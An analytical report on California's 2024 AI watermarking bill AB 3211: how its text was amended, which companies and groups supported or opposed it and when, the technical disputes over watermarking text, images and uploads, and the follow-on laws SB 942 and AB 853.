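# Industry support for and opposition to California's AB 3211, the 2024 AI watermarking bill

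## What AB 3211 would have required and how it was amended

California Assembly Bill 3211 (AB 3211), a 2024 bill, would have required makers of generative AI systems to mark their systems' output. Large online platforms would have had to show the marks to users, and makers of cameras and phones would have had to offer a similar mark for real recordings. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, introduced the bill. Its outside sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a project of California Common Cause. OpenAI and Adobe supported the version that reached the Senate floor in August, while a coalition of technology and business associations had opposed the bill since its first committee hearing. The Assembly passed the bill without a dissenting vote, but the full Senate never voted on it.

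AB 3211 changed so much in six months that a claim that is true of one version may be false of the next. The February version made minor wording changes to the law on website privacy policies and did not concern AI. Wicks replaced the entire text on 21 March.

### The problem and the three-part plan

People have long doctored photographs, but doing it well used to take skill and time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, described how generative AI had removed that barrier and listed recent cases. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread on X. Between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents had received phone calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the state's primary. A multinational firm's Hong Kong office had lost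 $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the analysis for a June hearing, raised another problem with convincing fakes, the "liar's dividend," in which a person caught on a genuine recording can call it synthetic because the public knows how good fakes have become.

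The bill would have required AI companies to mark everything their systems made as artificial, recording devices to be able to mark what they captured as real, and platforms to display both kinds of mark. Assembly staff saw "no real alternative", because no tool could perfectly identify AI content by examining it. If only AI output carried a mark, an unmarked picture might be a real photograph or might come from a system that marks nothing. The camera marks were meant to reduce that doubt. The bill could only partly address some of the harms the staff listed, such as robocalls to voters, because a person answering a call sees no platform label.

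### How the marks work

AB 3211 dealt with *provenance data*, meaning information about which AI system or device made a piece of content, when, and what was changed. If someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge in Sacramento, that information can stay with the picture in several ways.

A *watermark* is a signal in the content itself. The generator slightly changes the intensities of certain pixels to form a statistical pattern that viewers do not notice but the right software can detect. *Metadata* is information attached to the file, such as the date and camera model listed under a photograph's properties. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a technical standard for metadata with a cryptographic signature, which lets software check who vouched for the information.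 A *digital fingerprint* is a value that the generator computes from the image and stores in a database with the provenance data. It need not be attached to the image, since anyone who later computes the value of the same or a similar image can look up the record.

The user then posts the picture of the bridge on a social network. The platform's software reads the signed metadata and labels the post, and a viewer who taps the label learns that the picture is synthetic and which company's system made it. If the user posted a screenshot instead, the file would lack the original metadata, and the platform would have to find the watermark or match the fingerprint. If it found nothing, later versions of the bill required an "unknown provenance" label. How often marks survive handling such as screenshotting became one of the main disputes over the bill.

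Another method, *post-hoc detection*, does not rely on the generator. It uses machine-learning models that look for subtle patterns typical of AI output, and the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Brookings Institution guide on it. Until August, the bill required platforms to attempt two very different tasks: reading marks in files and guessing whether unmarked files were AI-generated.

### Four stages of the text

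CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), a page in the news organisation's database of California legislation, reproduces the successive versions of the bill, along with votes and staff analyses. The bill's main duties changed as follows.

| | 21 March | 18 April to 10 June | 24 June | 22–23 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marking by AI providers** | "Imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermarks in all output, including text | Same duty; "maximally indelible" now measured by state-of-the-art techniques and industry standards | As on 10 June | Provenance data "difficult to remove" (23 August: "or disassociate"), by watermark, metadata or fingerprint; only for providers whose systems can make realistic fakes; text no longer named |
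| **Platforms** | Label content by origin; detect unmarked AI content; make users declare AI uploads; disable accounts that post undeclared fakes | No disabling of accounts; from 10 June, users declare only where the platform finds no provenance data, and an "unknown provenance" label appears | As on 10 June | Label machine-readable provenance data found in AI content; label content without readable data "unknown provenance" |
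| **Cameras and recorders** | Offer two watermarks, compatible with standards including C2PA's | C2PA no longer named; from 10 June, one watermark, with no personal data by default | As on 10 June | Offer provenance data that is "difficult to remove"; users may decline it |
| **Start** | Providers 1 February 2025; platforms 1 March 2025; cameras 1 January 2026 | Same | 1 July 2026 for all | 1 July 2026 for all |
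| **Maximum penalty per violation** | $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | Same | $500,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $50,000 | 22 August: same; 23 August: $100,000 and $25,000 |

The April amendments dealt mostly with duties that some companies could not have met. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that the March definition of a provider covered websites that only host other people's AI systems and cannot edit them. The March text also required each provider to supply a decoder (software that reads a watermark) that could check hundreds or thousands of items a minute. Staff expected the cost to keep all but large, established companies from releasing systems. The amended text required only a tool for checking single items. The amendments removed the order to disable accounts because it raised free-speech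 problems under the First Amendment. They also removed a clause that would in effect have banned open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

The California Legislature's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the bill's text of 10 June, gave providers 96 hours to report a serious flaw in their marking, up from 24, but also introduced two databases. Any system capable of producing "potentially deceptive content" would have had to store a fingerprint of every such item where viewers could look it up, and platforms that detected deceptive content without standard watermarks would have had to share fingerprints with one another and with the state. The text also deleted an exemption that would have let older AI systems stay available without watermarks if, for example, the provider published a decoder that was at least 99 percent accurate.

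An amendment two weeks later set a single start date of July 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee had doubted that everyone covered by the bill could build the required technology in time, and Wicks agreed to the delay. It would allow time for the technology to advance and for legislators to adjust the law in 2025.

The August rewrite changed the bill most. Senate floor staff wrote that it "substantially narrowed and restructured the bill". It removed both databases, the duty to detect unmarked AI content and the declarations by users. Chatbots no longer had to announce themselves and obtain consent before a conversation, and a simpler transparency report from platforms replaced the audited annual risk reports. The threshold for a large platform rose from one million California users in a year to two million a month. Providers still had to offer the public a detection tool, test how well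 their marks resisted removal and forgery, and send the results to the state's Department of Technology. The bill also still banned removal tools, but only those whose primary purpose was to strip provenance data in a way likely to deceive.

The drafters probably meant the final version to exclude written text. Until August, the definitions of a generative AI system, synthetic content and a watermark all named text. In the version of 23 August, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), they name only images, video and audio. The drafters also deleted the platforms' duty to detect deceptive writing. But the bill still defined synthetic content as "information, including images, videos, and audio", and "including" leaves the list open. A lawyer could have argued that a company whose chatbot also makes realistic pictures had to mark the chatbot's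 essays as well.

Assembly staff had explained in April why text is hard to watermark, using the example of a watermark that consists of the word "banana" appearing ten times. Nobody would notice it in a document of tens of thousands of words, but it would be obvious in a passage of 100 words.

Earlier versions of the platform clause required a label that told viewers when content was real. The final August text instead required platforms to disclose provenance data found in *synthetic* content, so a photograph signed by a camera would have stood out mainly by lacking the "unknown provenance" label. That label would probably have appeared on a lot of ordinary material, because camera marks were optional, older devices would get them only where an update was feasible and secure, and platforms had to label any upload without readable provenance data.

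### Penalties

Until late June, the bill would have let the Department of Technology fine a violator $1 million or 5% of its global annual revenue, whichever was greater. The percentage is the larger figure for firms with revenue above $20 million. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calculated that Meta, which had revenue of $134 billion in 2023, could have been fined $6.7 billion for one violation. The rule was also harsh on small firms, since a start-up with $2 million in revenue could have lost half of it over a single unintended violation.

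The Senate Judiciary Committee called these penalties "extremely excessive", and Wicks accepted fixed maximums of $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations and $50,000 for the rest. The amendments of 23 August cut them again, to $100,000 and $25,000. Meta would have had to commit 67,000 violations at the final top rate to owe $6.7 billion. However, the final text did not define what counted as a single violation, so a company of Meta's size could have reached a total like that quickly if every unlabelled post had counted separately.

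### Votes, cost and the inactive file

No Assembly member voted against the bill. Three committees approved it 10–0, 10–0 and 14–0, and the full house passed it 62–0 on 22 May, with 18 members not voting. That vote was on the April text, which still included the 5% penalty. In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 8–2 on 18 June, the Governmental Organization Committee 10–2 on 25 June and the Appropriations Committee 4–2 on 15 August. The August text, which OpenAI and Adobe supported, came a week after the last of these votes, so the record on CalMatters shows no vote on passing it by any committee or either house.

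Appropriations Committee staff estimated, based on the June text, that the bill would cost the Department of Technology "tens of millions of dollars annually". The itemised figures total only $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that, for 12 permanent staff, outside consultants and training. Staff warned that consultants might cost two or three times as much if the state could not recruit AI specialists, but even tripling the whole yearly sum gives only $9.3 million. The floor analyses repeated the estimate unchanged in late August, by which time the department no longer had to write regulations for the law.

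By 26 August the bill was ready for a final Senate vote. On 31 August the Senate ordered it "to inactive file at the request of Senator Gonzalez". The inactive file holds bills that have reached the floor but that no one is bringing to a vote. A member can revive such a bill during the session, but 31 August was the last day for passing ordinary bills in the two-year session, so AB 3211 lapsed without a final Senate vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards Act (Bill No. AB 3211)* (2024) wrongly records a rejection by the State Assembly, which had passed the bill in May.

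The official record gives no reason for the request. Gonzalez's legislative history does not suggest hostility to the subject either. Gonzalez authored SB 1216, the 2022 law that directs a state agency to study deepfakes and ways of establishing where digital content comes from.

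## Who supported the bill, who opposed it and when

AB 3211's opponents had all taken their positions by June 2024, but its best-known corporate supporters joined only in the second half of August. Legislative staff list organisations that register a position on a bill, and four of these lists show how the two sides changed. In the table, "industry coalition" means TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice.

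| List | In support | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly privacy committee, April | The sponsor and four other civic groups; Oakland Privacy offers support if Wicks amends the bill | The industry coalition |
| Senate Judiciary Committee, 18 June | The sponsor and 14 others, among them SEIU California | The industry coalition and Oakland Privacy |
| Senate floor staff, 15 August | Steg.AI joins | No change |
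| Senate floor staff, 25 August | Adobe, Digimarc and OpenAI join | No change |

CalMatters also lists 23 supporters and five opponents in a single table. The table gives no dates, so a reader could easily think OpenAI supported the bill from the start.

### The civic groups and Oakland Privacy

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) sponsored AB 3211, meaning it proposed the bill and campaigned for it. Many of the groups that joined CITED worked on voting, immigrant communities or online disinformation. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors and SEIU California, the state arm of a large service workers' union, also supported the bill.

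A group of supporters that included SEIU California told the Senate Judiciary Committee that deepfakes had already undermined or influenced elections in Bangladesh, Slovakia and Argentina. They also cited a fall in the US stock market caused by fake photographs of an attack on the Pentagon. They accepted that the bill would not end such harms, but thought it could "dramatically reduce" them.

CITED mainly argued that California should act, since it could drive change across the country while Congress did nothing. In its view, the only federal action was President Biden's executive order on AI, which told the Department of Commerce to develop guidance on authenticating content. CITED also said that EU regulators who had worked on the AI Act had contributed to the bill. The industry coalition used the same executive order to argue that California should let the department finish the standards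 it was already working on.

Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group, was at first closer to CITED's position than to the industry's, but by June it opposed the bill. It thought the scope was too wide and urged Wicks to focus on especially troublesome content instead of imposing blanket requirements. It also wanted wording that did not favour any one technology.

The August rewrite partly met both requests, because it covered fewer systems and no longer required watermarks. Oakland Privacy was still listed as an opponent on 25 August. It may have found the changes too small, or staff may have carried over its June position.

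### The industry coalition

The four associations had registered their opposition by the first committee hearing in April, and they kept writing against the bill as it advanced. In TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), they urged a vote against the April text, but the Assembly passed it. On 11 June TechNet (2024) and its partners wrote to Senator Thomas Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. On 26 August TechNet (2024) and the other three associations told Wicks that they also opposed the final text.

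All three documents begin with the same complaint about "overly prescriptive and technological infeasible requirements". The rest of the August letter was milder. The associations thanked Wicks for amendments that addressed some of their concerns and wrote of "significant progress". They dropped two of their June complaints, that nobody could watermark text and that the penalties were unjustifiable.

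Most of the associations' remaining objections concerned camera makers and platforms. Platforms would have had to label everything their users uploaded. The main remaining objection to AI providers' duties was narrower and concerned the full reports they would have had to send the state on how well their marks withstood attack. The associations wanted the bill to allow redactions and keep the reports confidential.

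They also looked forward to continuing the work "next year", although the Senate could still have passed the bill that week.

### OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft

OpenAI's support became public on 26 August, when Reuters reported on a letter to Wicks from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer (Tong, 2024, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*). Kwon wrote that new technology and standards could help people avoid confusing human-made content with "photorealistic AI-generated content". OpenAI thought this especially important in an election year.

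According to the official lists, OpenAI registered between 15 and 25 August, which could have been before or after the bill was rewritten on 22 August. Kwon's use of the word "photorealistic" is weak evidence that Kwon had the new text in mind, because the word entered the bill's opening findings only with that rewrite.

Earlier that month, Kwon had written to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose another California bill, SB 1047. It would have required companies that spend more than $100 million developing an AI model to test it for safety and submit to outside audits. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI supports California bill requiring AI watermarking* (2024), Kwon warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, and called instead for a "clear federal framework".

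That argument would also have applied to AB 3211, and the industry coalition was using a version of it to oppose the bill. OpenAI evidently did not object to every state law on AI. The two bills also differed greatly, since SB 1047 dealt with the development of a company's most powerful models and AB 3211 with marks on what its systems produced.

Adobe supported the bill. In a statement to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California’s AI Watermarking Bill*, Anne Perkins, Adobe's director of policy and government relations, said the company had provided technical expertise on provenance technology to help create the bill and had "always been aligned" with its goal. But her praise was for "today's bill", and Adobe could have shared the goal from the beginning and still disliked the earlier drafts. The list of 15 August does not include Adobe as a supporter.

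The evidence that Microsoft supported the bill is weaker. Jackson reported that the news site TechCrunch had seen letters of support from Adobe and Microsoft. Jackson asked Microsoft for comment but printed no reply. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* attributes Microsoft's position only to what "reports suggest".

Microsoft is missing from the 25 August list, which staff reused in their 27 August analysis. A letter that arrived on 26 August would not have been included in either. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft wrote in support but too late to be listed, though this relies on one news outlet's account of having seen the letter.

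### BSA's criticism in April

Adobe and Microsoft belonged to BSA, also called The Software Alliance, a trade association for business software companies. On 9 April BSA (2024) wrote to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, about AB 3211 and AB 3050, another watermarking bill. Jackson reported that BSA objected to the range of content companies would have to watermark and to their having to provide tools for checking watermarks. It called the system for reporting failures and notifying others of them, which then had a 24-hour deadline, "unworkable". BSA did accept watermarks as one aspect of transparency, according to ITPro.

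By late August, the bill no longer included the notification duty and covered a narrower range of content. Providers still had to offer a detection tool, but they could rely on one from a third party. The amendments appeared to Jackson to have satisfied the companies, and comparing BSA's complaints with the final text supports this.

Fordham's *California's AI Safety Bill*, a short blog post, claims that the trade group BSA came to accept the bill. It cites no statement from BSA, and none of the four official lists names BSA as a supporter or opponent. The blogger may have mistaken the members' letters for a change in the association's position.

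PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024) attributes the words "unworkable" and "overly burdensome" to OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft, and concludes that the three had changed their minds. The words came from BSA, a trade association whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Because BSA speaks for its members collectively, its letter is some evidence that the two companies had reservations in April, but it does not prove that either opposed the bill.

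Even that link is uncertain for OpenAI. BSA (2024) listed OpenAI as a member in a letter of 11 June on SB 1047, but OpenAI may not yet have been a member when BSA wrote about AB 3211 two months earlier.

### Why the companies may have supported the bill

In their published statements, the companies discussed elections, trust and deepfakes but not their commercial interests, so any account of those interests is inference.

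The explanation that best fits the dates is that OpenAI and Adobe supported the bill because its requirements had been eased. Neither company was on the list of supporters on 15 August, but both were on 25 August. Between those dates, Wicks removed much of what had made the bill expensive for AI providers. The drafters may also have negotiated the changes with the companies in return for their support. Adobe's technical help makes that plausible, but Perkins did not say when Adobe gave it or which provisions it influenced.

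The companies had also already invested in the kind of marking that the final bill allowed. Adobe and Microsoft belonged to C2PA, and OpenAI had announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 model. Metadata could hardly have met the earlier drafts' requirement for a "maximally indelible" watermark, but the August text allowed metadata that was difficult to remove. A company already using C2PA would have had less to do to comply than a rival that marked nothing.

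This cannot be the whole explanation, because Google also belonged to C2PA but never registered support. It had its own watermarking system, SynthID, which it had extended to video and text in May. One difference is that Google owned YouTube and the largest search engine, and would have had to label other people's content on both. OpenAI and Adobe ran nothing comparable in 2024, so the bill would have affected them mainly as makers of AI tools. Microsoft fits this pattern less well, because it owned LinkedIn and the search engine Bing.

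Jackson quotes two former OpenAI employees who complained that the company opposed SB 1047 even though it claimed to have voluntarily committed to most of the bill's requirements. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. If the former employees were right, a company may resist a law requiring something it already does voluntarily, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on existing practice as evidence of support.

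Steg.AI and Digimarc had a more direct interest, because both sell digital watermarking. The final bill let AI providers use "third-party technology" to meet their duties, so it could have brought both firms customers. Steg.AI registered while the bill still made watermarks compulsory. Digimarc appears only on the list of 25 August, when watermarks were already optional. A guaranteed market for watermarks therefore explains Steg.AI's support better than Digimarc's, although any marking law would probably have helped both.

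### Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, is on none of the four official lists for AB 3211. Its documented campaign that year was against SB 1047. Its senior director of technology policy wrote to oppose that bill in April (O'Boyle, 2024). *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (Chamber of Progress, 2024) announced a joint letter of 28 August asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

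NetChoice opposed AB 3211. Chamber of Progress signed the joint letter with NetChoice, but there is no documented statement from Chamber of Progress opposing the bill.

### SB 942, AB 853 and the 2026 amendments

Nineteen days after AB 3211 lapsed, California adopted part of the bill's plan through SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, by Senator Josh Becker. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB942 Compare Versions* (2024) dates Newsom's approval to 19 September 2024. The act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden, machine-readable marks in the images, video and audio that their systems make, and to offer the public a free detection tool.

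In their August letter on AB 3211, the same four associations complained mostly about platforms and cameras. But they also opposed SB 942, which put its main duties on AI providers, when the bill was before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, according to committee staff.

Wicks returned in 2025 with AB 853, again sponsored by CITED. Committee staff presented the bill as the next step after SB 942. It covered platforms and recording devices, which AB 3211 had covered but SB 942 had not, and also websites that host AI systems. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a Senate floor analysis, gives the Assembly vote as 58–2. Amendments of 5 September 2025 added exemptions and removed several requirements on platforms and device makers, whose duties had most concerned the industry coalition a year earlier.

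AB 853 became law that year. The September amendments also postponed the start of SB 942 for AI providers from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

Two bills in 2026 proposed further changes to the act. On 16 April, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered Wicks's AB 2713, which dealt with the inspection of provenance data. Becker's broader bill, SB 1000, would extend the marking duty to AI providers of every size but no longer require them to offer users a visible label. Becker made it an urgency bill so that the changes could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 33–1.

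SB 1000 had no registered opponents by the Assembly hearing on 16 June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) lists both TechNet and CITED as "support if amended", the position Oakland Privacy first took on AB 3211.

The two organisations wanted different amendments. TechNet welcomed the removal of visible labels, which it called "unfeasible", and asked for an exemption for AI systems supplied to businesses. It also wanted companies that license an AI system to be directly responsible for keeping its marks working, so that developers would not have to police their licensees. CITED welcomed the bill's extension to smaller providers but objected to the removal of visible labels, because they are the easiest way for a consumer to see where something came from.

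TechNet's support was a clear change from its opposition in 2024. By this time, however, the marking duty was already law and due to start in less than seven weeks, and the bill TechNet supported would relax several of the duty's terms.

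## The dispute over whether marking and labelling would work

The industry coalition said it shared AB 3211's aim of making online content more trustworthy, but it mainly objected that the bill required things nobody could do. That was true of only some requirements, and the August amendments removed several of the hardest. After the session ended, CCIA called large-scale implementation of the bill "challenging", a milder word than "infeasible" and "impossible", which the coalition had used in its letters.

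### Marking text

The coalition's position on text softened within two months. At the April hearing, Khara Boender of CCIA testified that a large language model "is unable to watermark AI-generated text", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). TechNet and its partners wrote in their floor alert against the April version that "there isn't a program that can watermark text". On 14 May Google announced that its SynthID system could watermark text. By 11 June, TechNet (2024) and the other associations were describing text watermarking as "still in its infancy" and the requirement as "nearly impossible" to meet, although the same letter later repeated that platforms "cannot watermark text content". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 18 June hearing quoted the earlier, unqualified claim and reported Google's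 announcement two pages later.

At the April hearing, Wicks had cited SynthID's beta testing as a sign that the technology was coming, but SynthID did not yet cover text.

A simple scheme shows why text is difficult. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several reasonable choices for the next one. The provider secretly picks half of the vocabulary as favoured words, and the model leans towards them wherever it has a choice. To test a passage of T words, the provider counts how many are on the secret list and calls that number g. A person who has never seen the list will use favoured words about half the time, so the expected count is T/2, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The test measures how many standard deviations separate the actual count from the expected one:

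z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

Suppose 70% of the words are on the list. In a 200-word passage, that is 140 words, 40 more than expected, and z is 5.7. A count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million passages. In a 20-word post, 70% is only 14 words, and z is 1.8. About 58,000 of every million 20-word posts by people would score at least that high, and a platform that treated 1.8 as proof would wrongly flag them.

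If 70% of its words are favoured, a passage needs about 100 words for z to reach 4. Making the model favour those words more strongly helps only a little with very short texts. Even a 20-word post made up entirely of favoured words would have a z of 4.5, and it would probably read oddly. Editing also weakens the mark. If a user rewrites half of the 200-word passage, the expected number of favoured words falls to about 120 and z falls to 2.8.

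Until August, the bill let a provider marking a small item leave out details such as the date and try to record only that the content was synthetic and who had made it. This would not have helped much with a 20-word post, because the calculation above is already limited to detecting whether the passage carries the mark at all.

The coalition was wrong, at least after May, to say that nobody could watermark text, but it had a good case about short posts and edited writing. The August rewrite largely met the objection by no longer naming text. California has not returned to the idea since. SB 942's detection tool is for audio, images and video, according to a 2026 analysis from the California Legislature. The voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in 2023 also covered only audio and visual content.

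Those commitments also exempted the default voices of AI assistants, which Boender had given as another example of something companies could not watermark. Google was already putting inaudible watermarks in AI-generated music, so some audio could be watermarked. But a two-second spoken reply, like a 20-word post, may well be too short to leave much room for a pattern.

### Marks that resist removal

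For images, the coalition relied on University of Maryland researchers who, it said, could "break all the currently available watermarking methods". The description fits the work of Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023). They used several published methods to make watermarked copies of 100 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They then attacked the copies and measured how well each detector could still tell them from unmarked images. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a random marked image a higher score than a random unmarked one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

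Against watermarks that change a picture only slightly, the researchers added random noise and had an image-generating model clean it up. With minimal changes to the images, this cut the scores of some methods to below 0.65. They also proved a limit that applies to any detector. If e₀ is the share of marked images that the detector misses and e₁ is the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags, then after the attack

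e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf(d / 2√2)

Here d is the distance between the marked and unmarked images relative to the amount of noise, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. For a very faint watermark, d is close to 0, so the two error rates add up to nearly 1 or more, which is no better than guessing. If d is 1, they add up to at least 0.62. The limit is weak for watermarks that change the image a lot.

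One of these, TreeRing, survived the noise attack. Saberi and colleagues defeated it by training a substitute detector and using it to find small alterations that would fool the real one. TreeRing's score fell to 0.14, although no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 255. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the attacked images as less likely to carry a watermark than unmarked images. The team also forged watermarks, so that detectors classified unmarked images as watermarked.

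The coalition overstated these results in two ways. The researchers broke only the methods they tested, not every method available. The coalition also said the researchers had inserted fake "credentials", but the study tested watermarks and classifiers that guess whether an image is fake from its appearance. It did not test signed metadata such as C2PA's, which is easy to strip from a file but which an attacker cannot forge in the same way, because the signature depends on a secret key. The researchers thought watermarking was becoming a more sensible choice than classifiers, because fakes keep getting harder to tell from real pictures.

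Researchers showed that a skilled attacker could remove or forge several kinds of mark. More recent work includes *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for the robustness of video watermarks, and *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026), which considers whether training a watermark to survive attack makes it less useful for authentication. This possible trade-off matters for AB 3211 because the bill would have required providers to test both whether others could remove their marks and whether their systems could put false marks on genuine content.

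Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in April that common editing and screenshot tools could strip watermarks. They also described how someone could run a real picture through a generator to have it marked as artificial. In their view, public detection tools made these problems worse because they let an attacker check whether an alteration had worked.

Wicks replied in June that "no system is perfect" but that robust watermarks, together with testing and disclosure, would make deception "far more difficult". This is a reasonable answer to the claim that marks must be unbreakable to be worth having. Many people who share AI pictures don't mean to deceive anyone or wouldn't bother to remove a mark, and their posts would still be labelled. But Wicks had argued for the bill by pointing to sexual deepfakes, scams and attempts to swing elections, and the people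 responsible for those have a reason to remove the marks.

Jason Schmelzer, who spoke for TechNet at the April hearing, raised another risk, that people might trust the marks too much and become easier to fool if the law went beyond what the technology could do. How serious this is depends largely on how many deceivers would remove or forge marks. The Maryland experiments don't show that, because they measured whether attacks worked, not how often people would use them.

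The August version of the bill set a looser standard for marks, which also took account of content quality and industry standards. The coalition's letter that month no longer mentioned the Maryland study.

### Labelling what users upload

The coalition wanted the bill to separate content made with a platform's own AI tools from content that users bring from elsewhere. The distinction makes technical sense because a platform knows that pictures from its own generator are synthetic, can mark them when it makes them, and has whatever it needs to read the marks later. When a user uploads a picture from another company's generator, the platform can read metadata in a common format if the file still has it, but it generally needs that company's detector to read a watermark. If the file has neither, the platform can only guess from the content whether AI made it.

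One of the April amendments made it harder for platforms to find and label synthetic uploads, which the bill still required them to do. The March text had required providers to supply high-speed detectors, partly for platforms to use, but Wicks dropped that requirement. The final text also let providers limit access to their detectors for security reasons.

When a platform has to guess which uploads are synthetic, even a small error rate can produce many false labels. If a platform received 10 million human-made uploads and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would put false labels on 100,000 genuine items. If it also received 500,000 unmarked AI items and caught 90% of them, it would correctly label 450,000, and about 18% of all its "synthetic" labels would be wrong. The trade-off that Saberi and colleagues identified for classifiers suggests this will not get easier, because a detector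 cannot be both accurate and hard to fool as real and fake images grow more alike.

The coalition was right about guessing, and Wicks removed the duty to guess in August. But as late as 27 August, Senate floor staff were still printing the coalition's old paragraph on third-party content in their analyses, which CalMatters reproduces. Senators who relied on those analyses would not have learned how the objection had changed.

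In its August letter, TechNet conceded that handling provenance data for images "may be close to technically feasible" but said the capability did not exist for video and audio. It also objected to having to "detect and affix provenance data to every single piece" of content. This objection was only partly accurate, because the bill's final text required platforms to disclose the machine-readable data that they detected in synthetic content. A platform that could not find or read any data by "technically feasible methods" could comply by labelling the item "unknown provenance".

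The bill would separately have required platforms to add their own name and the date and time of publication to what they published, along with the words "unknown creation process" if an item arrived without provenance data. Platforms already have this information, so the burden would have come from writing it into every upload in every format.

The coalition's earlier claim that nobody could reliably detect content from another company's tools was also too broad. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta had committed in February 2024 to labelling AI-made images on its social networks when it found standard industry markers in them. The commitment covered only images that still had their markers, but it included those made with other companies' tools.

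Whether provenance data survives depends partly on the platforms. If a platform discards metadata when it processes an upload, it cannot show that data to users, however carefully the provider marked the file. Another 2024 proposal, AB 1791 by Assemblymember Weber, would originally have barred social media platforms from removing provenance data from users' uploads.

The 2025 law AB 853 gives platforms a narrower duty. According to the California Legislature, from 1 January 2027 they must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and must let users inspect it. This is close to what the evidence supports, since platforms have to read known formats rather than guess. The duty has not started yet, so nobody can judge how well platforms comply.

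The associations also objected to the platform duties on privacy grounds. The bill required platforms to let users sign genuine content without giving up personal information, and the coalition said platforms could not verify people without collecting more data about them. Wicks deleted this requirement in August. In the floor alert, the associations also objected to a clause that let platforms study a user's typing rhythm to detect AI text, which they compared to spyware. The April amendments had already removed that clause.

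### Cameras and recorders

The bill's sponsor, CITED, wanted cameras to mark recordings at the point of creation so that people could tell authentic recordings from synthetic ones. The coalition answered in August that only "a handful of devices" on the market could make such marks and that it was unclear whether any video camera could. It proposed that each manufacturer offer at least one capable product, with further requirements phased in over time. Only customers who wanted the feature would then have to pay for it.

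The final text went much further and covered every newly manufactured recording device sold in California, but it did not define "recording device". The April version had listed cameras, phones and voice recorders. The option to add provenance data also had to work in third-party apps that bypass a phone's own camera software, so a phone maker could not have complied just by updating its own camera app.

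The coalition had a fair point about timing, but its remedy would have undercut the plan. If a manufacturer sold 20 models in equal numbers and fitted the feature to one, only 5% of its customers could mark their photographs. A genuine picture from any of the other 19 models would get the same "unknown provenance" label as a fake whose maker had stripped its marks. The associations did not estimate the feature's cost per device, so the argument about passing costs on to consumers is hard to assess. No camera maker registered a position on the bill under its own name.

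Lawmakers later accepted part of the argument. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AB 853 applies the duty to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. That is 18 months after AB 3211's start date. But the law does not adopt the one-product proposal, and it is stricter than AB 3211 in requiring devices to embed the data by default. The later date reflects what legislators thought manufacturers could manage, and a range of working products would be stronger evidence that the requirement is feasible.

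### Federal standards, test reports and label fatigue

In all three of its documents, the coalition asked California to wait for the Department of Commerce to finish its work under President Biden's executive order. In the meantime it preferred "disclosure", but did not explain what that would involve. A chatbot can easily tell its users that it is a machine. But once someone posts a generated picture elsewhere, disclosure depends on either a mark in the file or that person's honesty.

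Wicks did not wait for the federal process under President Biden's order, but the August text relied partly on outside standards. Providers had to follow guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, when they tested their marks, and provenance data had to follow widely adopted industry standards. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so a state that had waited for that process could have waited a long time. National consistency still benefits companies that sell the same product everywhere. California later sought some of that consistency by having AB 853 refer to specifications from standards bodies, which do not depend on a president's order.

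The complaint about test reports was more modest and easier to fix. Providers had to give the Department of Technology full reports, which could have helped attackers if they leaked or if someone obtained them through a public records request. The final text protected trade secrets and let providers refuse a university's request for a report if sharing it would weaken security, but it did not let them refuse the department on those grounds. The coalition asked for redactions, confidentiality and an exemption from the Public Records Act. These requests were compatible with the bill's purpose, but the August amendments did not grant them.

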